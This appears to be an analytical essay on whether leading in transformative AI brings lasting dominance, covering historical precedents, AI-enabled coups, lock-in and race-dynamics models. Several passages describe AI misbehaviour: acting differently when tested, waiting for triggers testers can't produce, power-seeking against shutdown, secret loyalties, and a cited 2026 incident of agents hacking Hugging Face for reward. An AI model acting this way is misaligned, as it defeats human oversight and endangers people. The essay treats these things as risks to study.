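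If AI added $10 trillion a year to world output and innovators kept 2% of it, they would still get $200 billion a year between them. Investors who paid $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and wanted a 5% annual return would need $75 billion of that, or more than a third. They may think that AI developers will keep much more than 2%, or that Anthropic will beat almost everyone else. They could be right on either point, since Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy and some innovators do far better. But the average is a good reason not to assume that a company will get rich in proportion to how useful its invention is.

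### If AI could do all the work

All this evidence comes from economies in which people do most of the work. Korinek and Vipra say that if AI could do all the work, the market for AI models would be the entire economy. A market that large could support several developers even if each had to spend trillions on training. But AI would then also do all AI research, which could let the leader pull further ahead.

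The price the leader could charge would depend on how much better its model was than its rivals' models. In the worked example, a rival whose model is worth $1 less per task limits the leader's price to $3. If the rival's model is worth at least $4 less, the leader can charge the full $6, as if it had no rival. A four-month lead is worth little today, but during a very fast takeoff it could create a gap that large, at least for the hardest work. Customers would still have no reason to pay extra for a superintelligence to do bookkeeping that an older model did perfectly well.

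A leading developer that kept its best model to itself could still make money by using it to design drugs, write software or trade shares. Its profit would depend on competition in those industries and on how quickly it could get factories, customers and legal approval. If it had no drug factory, for example, it would have to share its earnings from drugs with a company that did.

Chip suppliers could gain or lose. Demand for chips would rise if each one could replace several workers, but AI could also help competitors design chips as good as Nvidia's. Factories take longer to copy than designs, so chip manufacturers might keep their advantage longer than chip designers.

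If machines did all the work, Nordhaus's 2% would be a poor guide to who received most of the income. He measured only profits above the normal return on investment and left out what a company earns simply by owning useful machines. Pay for work now makes up roughly half of the world's income. Most of that would go to the owners of chips, robots, power plants and land, even if the AI's inventors still kept only 2% of its value. An AI developer would get a large part of it only if it also owned a large part of those assets.

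## Whether dominance would last and who would hold it

Even if one country's lead in AI grew large enough, in weapons or in wealth, for it to dominate the rest of the world, it might choose not to. If it did, it would still have to keep its power while rivals learned, leaders died and its own citizens changed their minds. The United States once had a lead that it never used to rule the world, and Britain lost its lead after using it for a century.

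### America's nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* suggests that in theory it could have used them to become a world government that no one could challenge. One option discussed was to build up the arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike and, if necessary, carry it out. Dialogue Review thinks this would have destroyed the Soviet capacity to develop a bomb, but American forces were probably too weak.

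The United States had very few atomic bombs in the late 1940s. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), it had fewer than a dozen bomb cores in 1946, while planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) puts the stockpile at barely fifty in June 1948. A war plan called Broiler needed 34 bombs for its first wave against 24 cities and assumed that enough would remain to repeat the attack.

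Delivering atomic bombs would have been just as hard. In 1947 the Air Force had 22 bombers that could carry one. They didn't have the range to reach every target and return, so some crews would have had to fly one way. Crews might not have found their targets, because the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and target folders were often out of date. The Soviet Union and its allies had 250 divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 American and European ones, and could probably have overrun Western Europe while the bombing went on.

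Money was short mainly because President Truman limited military spending. The planned military budget for 1946 was $49 billion even after cuts. For fiscal year 1950 he asked for $14.24 billion, although the armed services had said they needed $23.6 billion to maintain their existing forces. Battle writes that Truman feared rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. His government had also proposed putting all atomic resources, including the American arsenal, under an international authority, but the Soviet Union objected to the plan's verification measures.

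Atomic threats didn't achieve much. In September 1945 US Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that unless he stopped stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Their conference ended without an agreement.

Military weakness is enough to explain why the United States didn't conquer anyone before 1948, and probably before 1949. Money and time could fix that weakness, since the stockpile reached 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. But a government that wanted to rule the world would have had to rearm on a huge scale within four years, and Truman's government cut its forces instead. It is harder to tell how much restraint mattered, because Truman never had a force that could have won quickly. By 1953 the United States had over a thousand nuclear weapons, roughly ten times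 as many as the Soviet Union, and it still didn't attack, though by then the Soviets could have retaliated.

A leader in AI might escape some of these limits. Atomic bombs couldn't help build more bombs, but AI could help design weapons and run the factories that make them. The leader might also be more ruthless than Truman. One case can't show that every holder of such a lead would hold back, but it is a good reason not to assume that a lead automatically brings dominance.

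### Britain's industrial lead

In 1880 Britain made nearly a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. By 1913 its share had fallen to about 14%, while the United States made about a third. Britain had stopped trying to keep its technology at home decades earlier. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the remaining ban on machinery exports in 1843.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that inventing a technology first matters less than using it widely. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is useful in almost every industry, and the country that spreads it through its economy fastest gains the most. On his account, Britain rose because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for different trades. The United States later overtook it by spreading machine tools through its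 industries, even though Germany was ahead in chemicals.

In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said his book examines how technology, if it was the driving force, made Britain the most productive economy. He doesn't claim to have explained everything about Britain's rise.

If he is right, the first developer of transformative AI could lose to a country that is better at using it. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) imagines that the United States has the best model for hard mathematics while China uses AI in more of its factories, hospitals and government offices.

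The theory may fit AI less well as AI becomes able to install itself. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because countries had to train engineers, but AI could do much of the engineering. That would speed up adoption for followers as well as the leader, if followers could get good enough AI. Britain had no realistic way to stop the United States from industrialising, whereas a country with a decisive strategic advantage could forbid its rivals to catch up. Britain's decline is therefore good evidence that an ordinary economic lead fades, but much weaker evidence that a lead would fade if its holder could use force to protect it.

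### Could AGI keep a regime in power?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Those goals could be a dictator's or could include keeping future decisions democratic. They argue that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their argument supports premise 4 but not premise 3.

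Finnveden and colleagues look at why past governments fell and suggest that AGI could remove the main causes:

| Cause | Example | How AGI might remove it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world regime would have no foreign rivals | It would have to defeat or absorb them first |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI doesn't age, and medicine might stop people ageing | One analysis found that dictators who didn't age would rule only about four years longer on average |
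| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The regime would be too far ahead for an invention to help a weak faction | Someone might invent a better kind of AI |
| Rebellion | Soldiers or security forces join a coup | Loyal AI could replace them | The AI has to stay loyal |

**The regime has to preserve its goals exactly.** Written rules don't cover situations their authors didn't foresee, and once the authors are dead, nobody can ask them what they would have wanted. A regime could instead store its goals in an AI mind that can judge new cases, and keep many copies of it. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of developing an error before the next check. If the regime keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, the chance falls to about one in two billion.

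This works only if errors affect each copy independently. Storing the copies in different places protects them from earthquakes and fires, but not from a flaw they all share. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure whether a hack could cause worldwide damage if power were so centralised.

**Its AI systems have to keep following those goals.** This depends on solving the alignment problem, how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Nobody has solved it, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version. The regime could use AI that is no smarter than people and very expensive to check, because it would have no competitors left to exploit these limitations.

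Even AI that started out loyal might drift as it learned about the world. To limit this, the regime could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested, and use systems that had seen less to check their work. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI and give each the evidence in a different order. If the copies disagreed, the regime would know that something might be wrong.

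These checks are better at catching random drift than mistakes that every copy makes. A copy from the regime's first years would also have to learn a lot before it could judge a world centuries later, and it might be hard to tell whether a change of mind was drift or a sensible response to new facts. A regime that feared drift enough could ban troublesome ideas or stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely.

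Testing may not reveal disloyalty either. Rendall and colleagues note that today's leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Finnveden and colleagues reason that testers at least as capable as the AI would notice any clues that revealed the test, and could look for hidden intentions in the AI's internal computations. But they accept that an AI could wait for a signal its testers can't produce, and that nobody knows how well people will be able to interpret future systems' computations.

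**Dominance would last only if nobody else could overthrow the regime.** At the extreme, the regime could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times world output per person. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost about $880 a year. Finnveden and colleagues expect much lighter surveillance to be enough, since the regime would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or settling space without permission.

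This step depends most on the assumption of dominance. If two nuclear-armed blocs both had AGI, each might make its own government very hard to overthrow, but neither could impose its rule on the other.

Finnveden and colleagues also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If there is a fixed chance each year that the world enters a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly do so eventually. At 1% a year, the chance reaches 95% after about 300 years. But the lasting order could come from a treaty or from a country that started late, so this is not a reason to expect the first developer to hold power.

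A regime that lasted a century would satisfy premise 4; it wouldn't have to last millions of years. A century is long enough to matter to everyone now alive, and imperfectly loyal AI might be enough to keep a regime in power that long. A regime with uncontested dominance and reliably loyal AI could probably stay in power for a very long time, but gaining those advantages is harder than staying in power once it has them.

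### Rule by a small group

If AI can replace the people a regime depends on, it can also help a few people take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* that this could happen even in established democracies. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

Today even dictators rely on other people, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Enough of them can stop a coup by refusing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could weaken this check:

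- An organisation's AI workforce could be loyal to its leader alone, and not to the law.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and other people might then put those systems in important positions.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or weapons development.

In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson described how plotters could turn an existing military against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Building a private army looks hardest because it would need factories, which a government would have time to notice. Elected leaders have dismantled checks and balances many times without AI, so that route needs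 the least new technology.

All of this is still mostly theory, and *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post that presents the threat as convincing, says there has been little empirical work on it. Close competition between AI companies would also make exclusive access harder to get, at least while they keep releasing their best models. But a government that merged the companies into one secret project to stay ahead of China would remove that protection.

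A government could divide control over its most powerful AI, as the United States did with the bomb during its nuclear monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the bombs that Air Force bombers would carry, so a general who wanted to start a nuclear war would have needed the agency's help. However, the commission's secrecy meant that war planners didn't know how many bombs there were. A government that divided control over AI in a similar way would probably lose some speed.

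### If nobody controls the AI

The first developer might also lose control of its AI, in which case the AI would hold the advantage. Rendall and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning, a common training method, rewards an AI for doing what its trainers want but leaves them largely ignorant of why it behaves that way. Many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour in training, then to very different behaviour afterwards. An AI with the wrong goals could try to take control without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can switch the AI off.

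There is already some evidence of AI systems misbehaving, though not of one that could seize a country. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They also quote Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That still seems fair, and even a moderate risk means the first developer might lose control to its own AI instead of winning.

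A coup could make losing control of AI more likely. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power it had seized.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting about loss of control when he discusses China. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet he also says that a lead in AI would let Chinese projects dominate democracies militarily. The charge is a little unfair, because Amodei says this would be true "even if they avoid those risks". But he also assumes that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risks, and that assumption most needs defending.

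Developing transformative AI first would guarantee that a country wins only if the developer can control its AI and the people who control it still answer to the rest of the country. Suppose, for illustration, that being first guaranteed lasting dominance to whoever ended up in charge. If there were a 20% chance that the developer lost control of its AI and, if it kept control, a 20% chance that a small group seized power, the country's citizens would have a 64% chance of winning and a 36% chance of losing without any rival having overtaken them.

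## Whether the prize would justify putting speed ahead of safety

If the first developer could lose control of its own AI, everyone in the race has a reason to be careful. But many people who believe the winner would take everything conclude that delay is the greater danger, and that a country shouldn't let safety testing, regulation or international agreements slow it down.

### The case for racing

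Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case for it fairly. It assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it can dominate everyone else, that a country's security and prosperity depend on who that is, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They illustrate this with made-up values, of which only the order matters:

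| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

The zero explains most of the urgency. An authoritarian rival with a decisive advantage might abolish free elections everywhere and entrench its own rule, and a country couldn't prevent this by being careful. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. It warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

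Some supporters also argue that racing is good for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can spend part of it on making AI safe. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still finish first. Safety researchers may also need the most advanced systems, both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing down AI would slow down safety research as well as postpone new medicines and economic growth.

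### Close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

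A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, which is roughly how a firm believer in winner-takes-all might see it.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and e is 1. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.7. It would take that gamble, because a nearly 70% chance of success is better than certain defeat. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the follower can't win even with no precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

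More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If e stays at 1 and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A larger prize and a closer rival are both dangerous because they make it more tempting for the follower to gamble, and the leader has to respond.

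The surprising result is about information. Suppose µ is 2, so capability can vary twice as much as precautions. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

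Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell when cutting corners would decide whether they win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, because the leader can see a rival just behind it. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, an e of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if the capabilities are public.

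This complicates the case for more openness about AI. Inspections could help countries trust an agreement, but they could also show the leading country how close its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, so hiding everything isn't an obvious solution either. It may also no longer be possible. In 2013, researchers had so little idea which approach would lead to AI that they effectively didn't know their own capabilities, but companies can now compare their models on public benchmarks.

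### When a self-interested state would stop

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. In this model, a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that pauses and still wins never causes one.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. The main difference from the earlier model is that a catastrophe can be many times worse than losing, even if the winner takes everything.

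Roussel and colleagues also use a number, σ, for technological uncertainty. At their lower value of 0.1, a small advantage usually decides the race. With W set to 1, two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

Now let C be 5. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival can expect 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. It wins far more often, but the risk of catastrophe cancels out nearly all the benefit. The full set of results is:

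| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state should therefore pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, and this holds whenever C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, a state should race whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races. If σ is 0.2, racing gives a smaller advantage and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

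Whether a government would stop therefore depends on how bad it thinks catastrophe is compared with defeat. With W at 1, a C of 8.9 means that going from defeat to catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad as going from victory to defeat. Officials might not judge even human extinction to be that much worse than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could reason as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

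The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, because a leader gives up less by pausing. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. This leader should pause even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4, because it would still have a good chance of winning. But its lead also gives the follower more reason to race. The follower should keep racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals. If C were 3, equal rivals could both pause safely, while this leader would pause and its follower would race, with a roughly 6% chance of catastrophe.

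The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. The 15% figure comes from surveys about advanced AI in general, so it doesn't measure how much extra risk racing adds. The model compares fast, risky development with slow, safe development. The word "moratorium" is therefore misleading, because two states that pause still get superintelligence, in perfect safety, and one of them still wins. The thresholds don't apply to a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits as well as the risks.

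Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, which would raise the C they act on. They point to the safety declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. The trend since then is less clear. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the US government targeted all its probationary employees for dismissal, a group that included most of its AI staff.

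### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept most of the racers' assumptions and argue that racing is still unwise. Solving alignment would prevent only one of the catastrophes they worry about. People could still misuse AI that worked exactly as they intended, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could bring down important institutions, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems. Preventing these requires laws, treaties and public debate, which are hard to speed up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as very slow.

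Opponents of racing also have a good answer to the claim that safety research needs advanced AI. If racing makes progress twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more powerful one replaces it. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer feels unable to stop when an AI fails one.

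They therefore lower the value of a race between two countries from 2 to 1. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether or not it races, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and if the rival races, it is better, giving 1 instead of 0. So a supporter of racing could accept every correction and still favor racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but think such certainty is unrealistic. Their stronger argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. If holding back makes the rival much more likely to hold back too, the relevant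 comparison is between both holding back, which gives 3 each, and both racing, which gives 1 each.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks for the United States: it could lose the race it had started, the race could cause a war, or the AI could escape everyone's control. They worry less about a planned attack than about a crisis in which AI has shortened the time for decisions and neither side knows who is stronger. A weaker state might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Such a crisis would be especially dangerous over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

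They reply to Aschenbrenner that a lead makes people safer only if the leader spends it on safety. His plan also requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. They say the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. A supporter could answer that a later government might care more about alignment and would need a lead to act on that concern. That is reasonable, but a government that races now takes the risk immediately, and the later caution may never come.

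Other specialists disagree about the effect on war. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between rivals more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. The critiques of racing are also less independent than they appear, because Dung is an author of the moratorium paper and of both papers against racing.

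A country could reduce the risk without waiting for an agreement. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it should share what it learns about alignment, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### How belief in a race can start one

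The moratorium model shows how a false belief could cause a race. With equal states, W at 1 and C at 5, a state should pause unless it is more than about 80% sure that its rival will race. If politicians in both states become 90% sure that the other side will race, both states race. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right, although both would have preferred to pause.

When C is lower, states need much more trust in each other to pause. At a C of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least about 79% sure that its rival will too. A few speeches about winning could reduce that confidence enough to end a pause.

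Belief in the prize can have the same effect. Suppose C is 1.2 and both governments think the loser would still get 30% of the value of winning, so W is 0.7. Each would then pause if it expected the other to. If they come to believe that the winner takes everything, W rises to 1, and each should race even if it knows the other will pause. This could happen without their AI becoming any more powerful, and the new belief could be wrong.

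China was probably not racing to superintelligence when American politicians began to say it was. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign of such a race in China's public statements or actions, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. China could have a secret programme, and its public statements are weak evidence against one. But if it doesn't have one, American talk of a race gives it a reason to start one.

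### Decisions about pace in 2026

American policy in 2026 leaned toward racing. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from September in which Trump said that reining in AI took only a smart president. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", although the company he heads would have to slow down too. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training during the year. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company that paused alone would be making a mistake, so the pauses suggest that neither company always thinks it is in one. But a company that pauses part of its training can keep selling its existing models and resume when it likes. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what either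 company would do if it thought that stopping would make it lose the race.

The United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks could be most useful if each government wants to pause only if the other does, because the talks could help convince each that the other will. They would be much less useful if either government puts C so low that it would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

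Researchers at RAND have proposed that the United States avoid committing itself yet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises their "Freedom of Action" strategy, which responds to five things nobody knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage
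- whether technology controls can stop a rival's AI programme.

Trying to dominate may make sense if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States could keep it. If countries can agree to hold back, the options include a verified global halt and developing superintelligence jointly with China. RAND's list of strategies also includes building hardened settlements, in case everything else fails and some people have to survive a hostile AI.

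Until the answers are clearer, RAND wants the government to fund things that would be useful in many of these cases, including ways to verify agreements, better information about computing power at home and abroad, security agencies that can use AI, and emergency plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seat belts or brakes.

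Keeping options open also carries risks. If a rival really were months from a decisive advantage, money spent on safety might be money the United States needed to win. But an all-out race would leave too little trust for an agreement, so a government that races first can't expect to have the same choices later.

Other RAND publications also express scepticism about a sprint. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race rather than on winning it or slowing it down. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, in which reaching AGI first isn't the finish line. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks to a model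 of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Some risks may be wrong to take whatever the benefit. Cibralic argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) that leaders may put their own citizens first only when choosing among strategies that respect a limit on catastrophic and irreversible risk to anyone. This limit would rule out accepting a serious chance of human extinction in return for national dominance. A supporter of racing could reply that permanent rule by a foreign dictator would also be catastrophic and irreversible. That reply works only if the rival is likely to win such power and racing is likely to prevent it. A government would need good evidence of both before taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

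## Whether larger stakes make other issues secondary

Supporters and opponents of racing often agree that AI matters more than anything else governments deal with, and some of them conclude that other issues are secondary. They could mean any of four things:

- Other issues have smaller stakes. A famine in one country matters less than the future of humanity. But relief can't wait, each dollar may do an unusual amount of good, and the survivors will still be alive if AI later transforms farming.
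- An extra hour or dollar does less good on other issues. In a nuclear crisis, hundreds of millions of lives may depend on a decision that nobody can postpone, yet one more diplomat may add almost nothing to the hundreds already at work.
- Other issues can wait. The resources of space are vast, and a good negotiator might do a lot to divide them fairly, but could do it just as well in 20 years.
- AI will wipe out whatever people achieve on other issues. Suppose a new disease is about to kill billions, and AI will make today's vaccine factories useless five years from now. Building the factories is still urgent and enormously valuable.

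Each example fits only one of the four meanings, so no meaning implies another. The usual case for premise 5 starts from the first meaning, because lasting dominance would have enormous stakes. Concluding that a government should spend less time on housing also requires defending at least one of the other three.

### The argument from enormous stakes

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars, and he assumed that ten billion people could live around each. On these figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

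Bostrom concluded from this that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Reducing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

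Bostrom's figures concern whether humanity has a long future at all, and they depend little on which country develops the technology. Supporters of racing therefore can't simply apply them to a rival's victory, which would have comparable stakes only if the rival would permanently ruin most of that future.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes how an authoritarian country that was far enough ahead in superintelligence could take over the world and use loyal AI to make its rule permanent. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning from roughly a century from now onwards. The usual objection is that the effects we can predict fade long before then. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some outcomes, such as extinction or permanent dictatorship, would last if they happened.

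They compare work on AI safety and policy with antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, although expert estimates tend to be between 1% and 10%. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes, which reduces the total risk by 1 in 100,000. The value of that reduction depends on how many people they expect to live in the future:

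| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI, or the equivalent | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24, their main estimate | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10^18, as if humanity had a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10^14, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 100 | 4,000 times as many |

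### What could bring the numbers down

Showing that a winner-takes-all outcome is improbable isn't enough to defeat an argument with stakes this large. Forecasts that AI must end in total victory or total disaster could fail, as a similar forecast by Bertrand Russell did. In 1951 he predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened. But even if an AI catastrophe were 100 times less likely than Greaves and MacAskill assume, $100 spent on preventing one would still do 40 times as much good as $100 spent on bednets, on their lowest estimate of future lives.

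A more promising question is whether extra effort can change the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on this, so the 1% is their own judgement. If $1 billion prevented only 0.001% of catastrophes, and catastrophe were also 100 times less likely, $100 would save 0.001 lives, 25 times fewer than if it were spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill give this combination themselves and call it unreasonable, but they accept that others disagree.

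Their estimate is for carefully targeted work on AI safety and policy, so it doesn't cover every effort to influence who wins. An extra official or campaigner may have almost no effect on a contest between the United States and China. The effort could also backfire, for example if a programme to keep one country ahead made its rival race harder. If an effort had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit would be only 2% of the benefit if it were certain to help. If it were slightly more likely to do harm, a larger future would increase the expected harm.

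People have been badly wrong about the far future before. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of supporting science. They reply that one can allow for unknown possibilities and still make estimates. That is fair, but it is a stronger argument for cheap research into what would help than for any particular plan.

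A simple example shows how larger stakes and a smaller effect can work against each other. Suppose solving problem A is worth 100 times as much as solving problem B, but an extra person has 1,000 times less influence on it:

| | Value of solving it | How much an extra person improves the chance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 100 | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| Problem B | 1 | 1 in a thousand | 0.001 |

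Suppose problem A matters 100 times as much as problem B, but an extra person would solve 1,000 times as large a share of B as of A. That person would do ten times as much good on B. If A mattered a million times as much as B, the same person would do 1,000 times as much good on A. Neither the stakes nor the person's influence is enough on its own to settle where they should work.

### Tiny chances and distant people

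The argument also relies on expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people on average, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

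They point out that refusing such gambles has odd consequences too. Many small steps can lead from the safe option to the wild gamble, each making success very slightly less likely and the prize much bigger. Anyone who accepts the safe option but refuses the wild gamble must, at some step, turn down a much bigger prize because of a tiny increase in risk.

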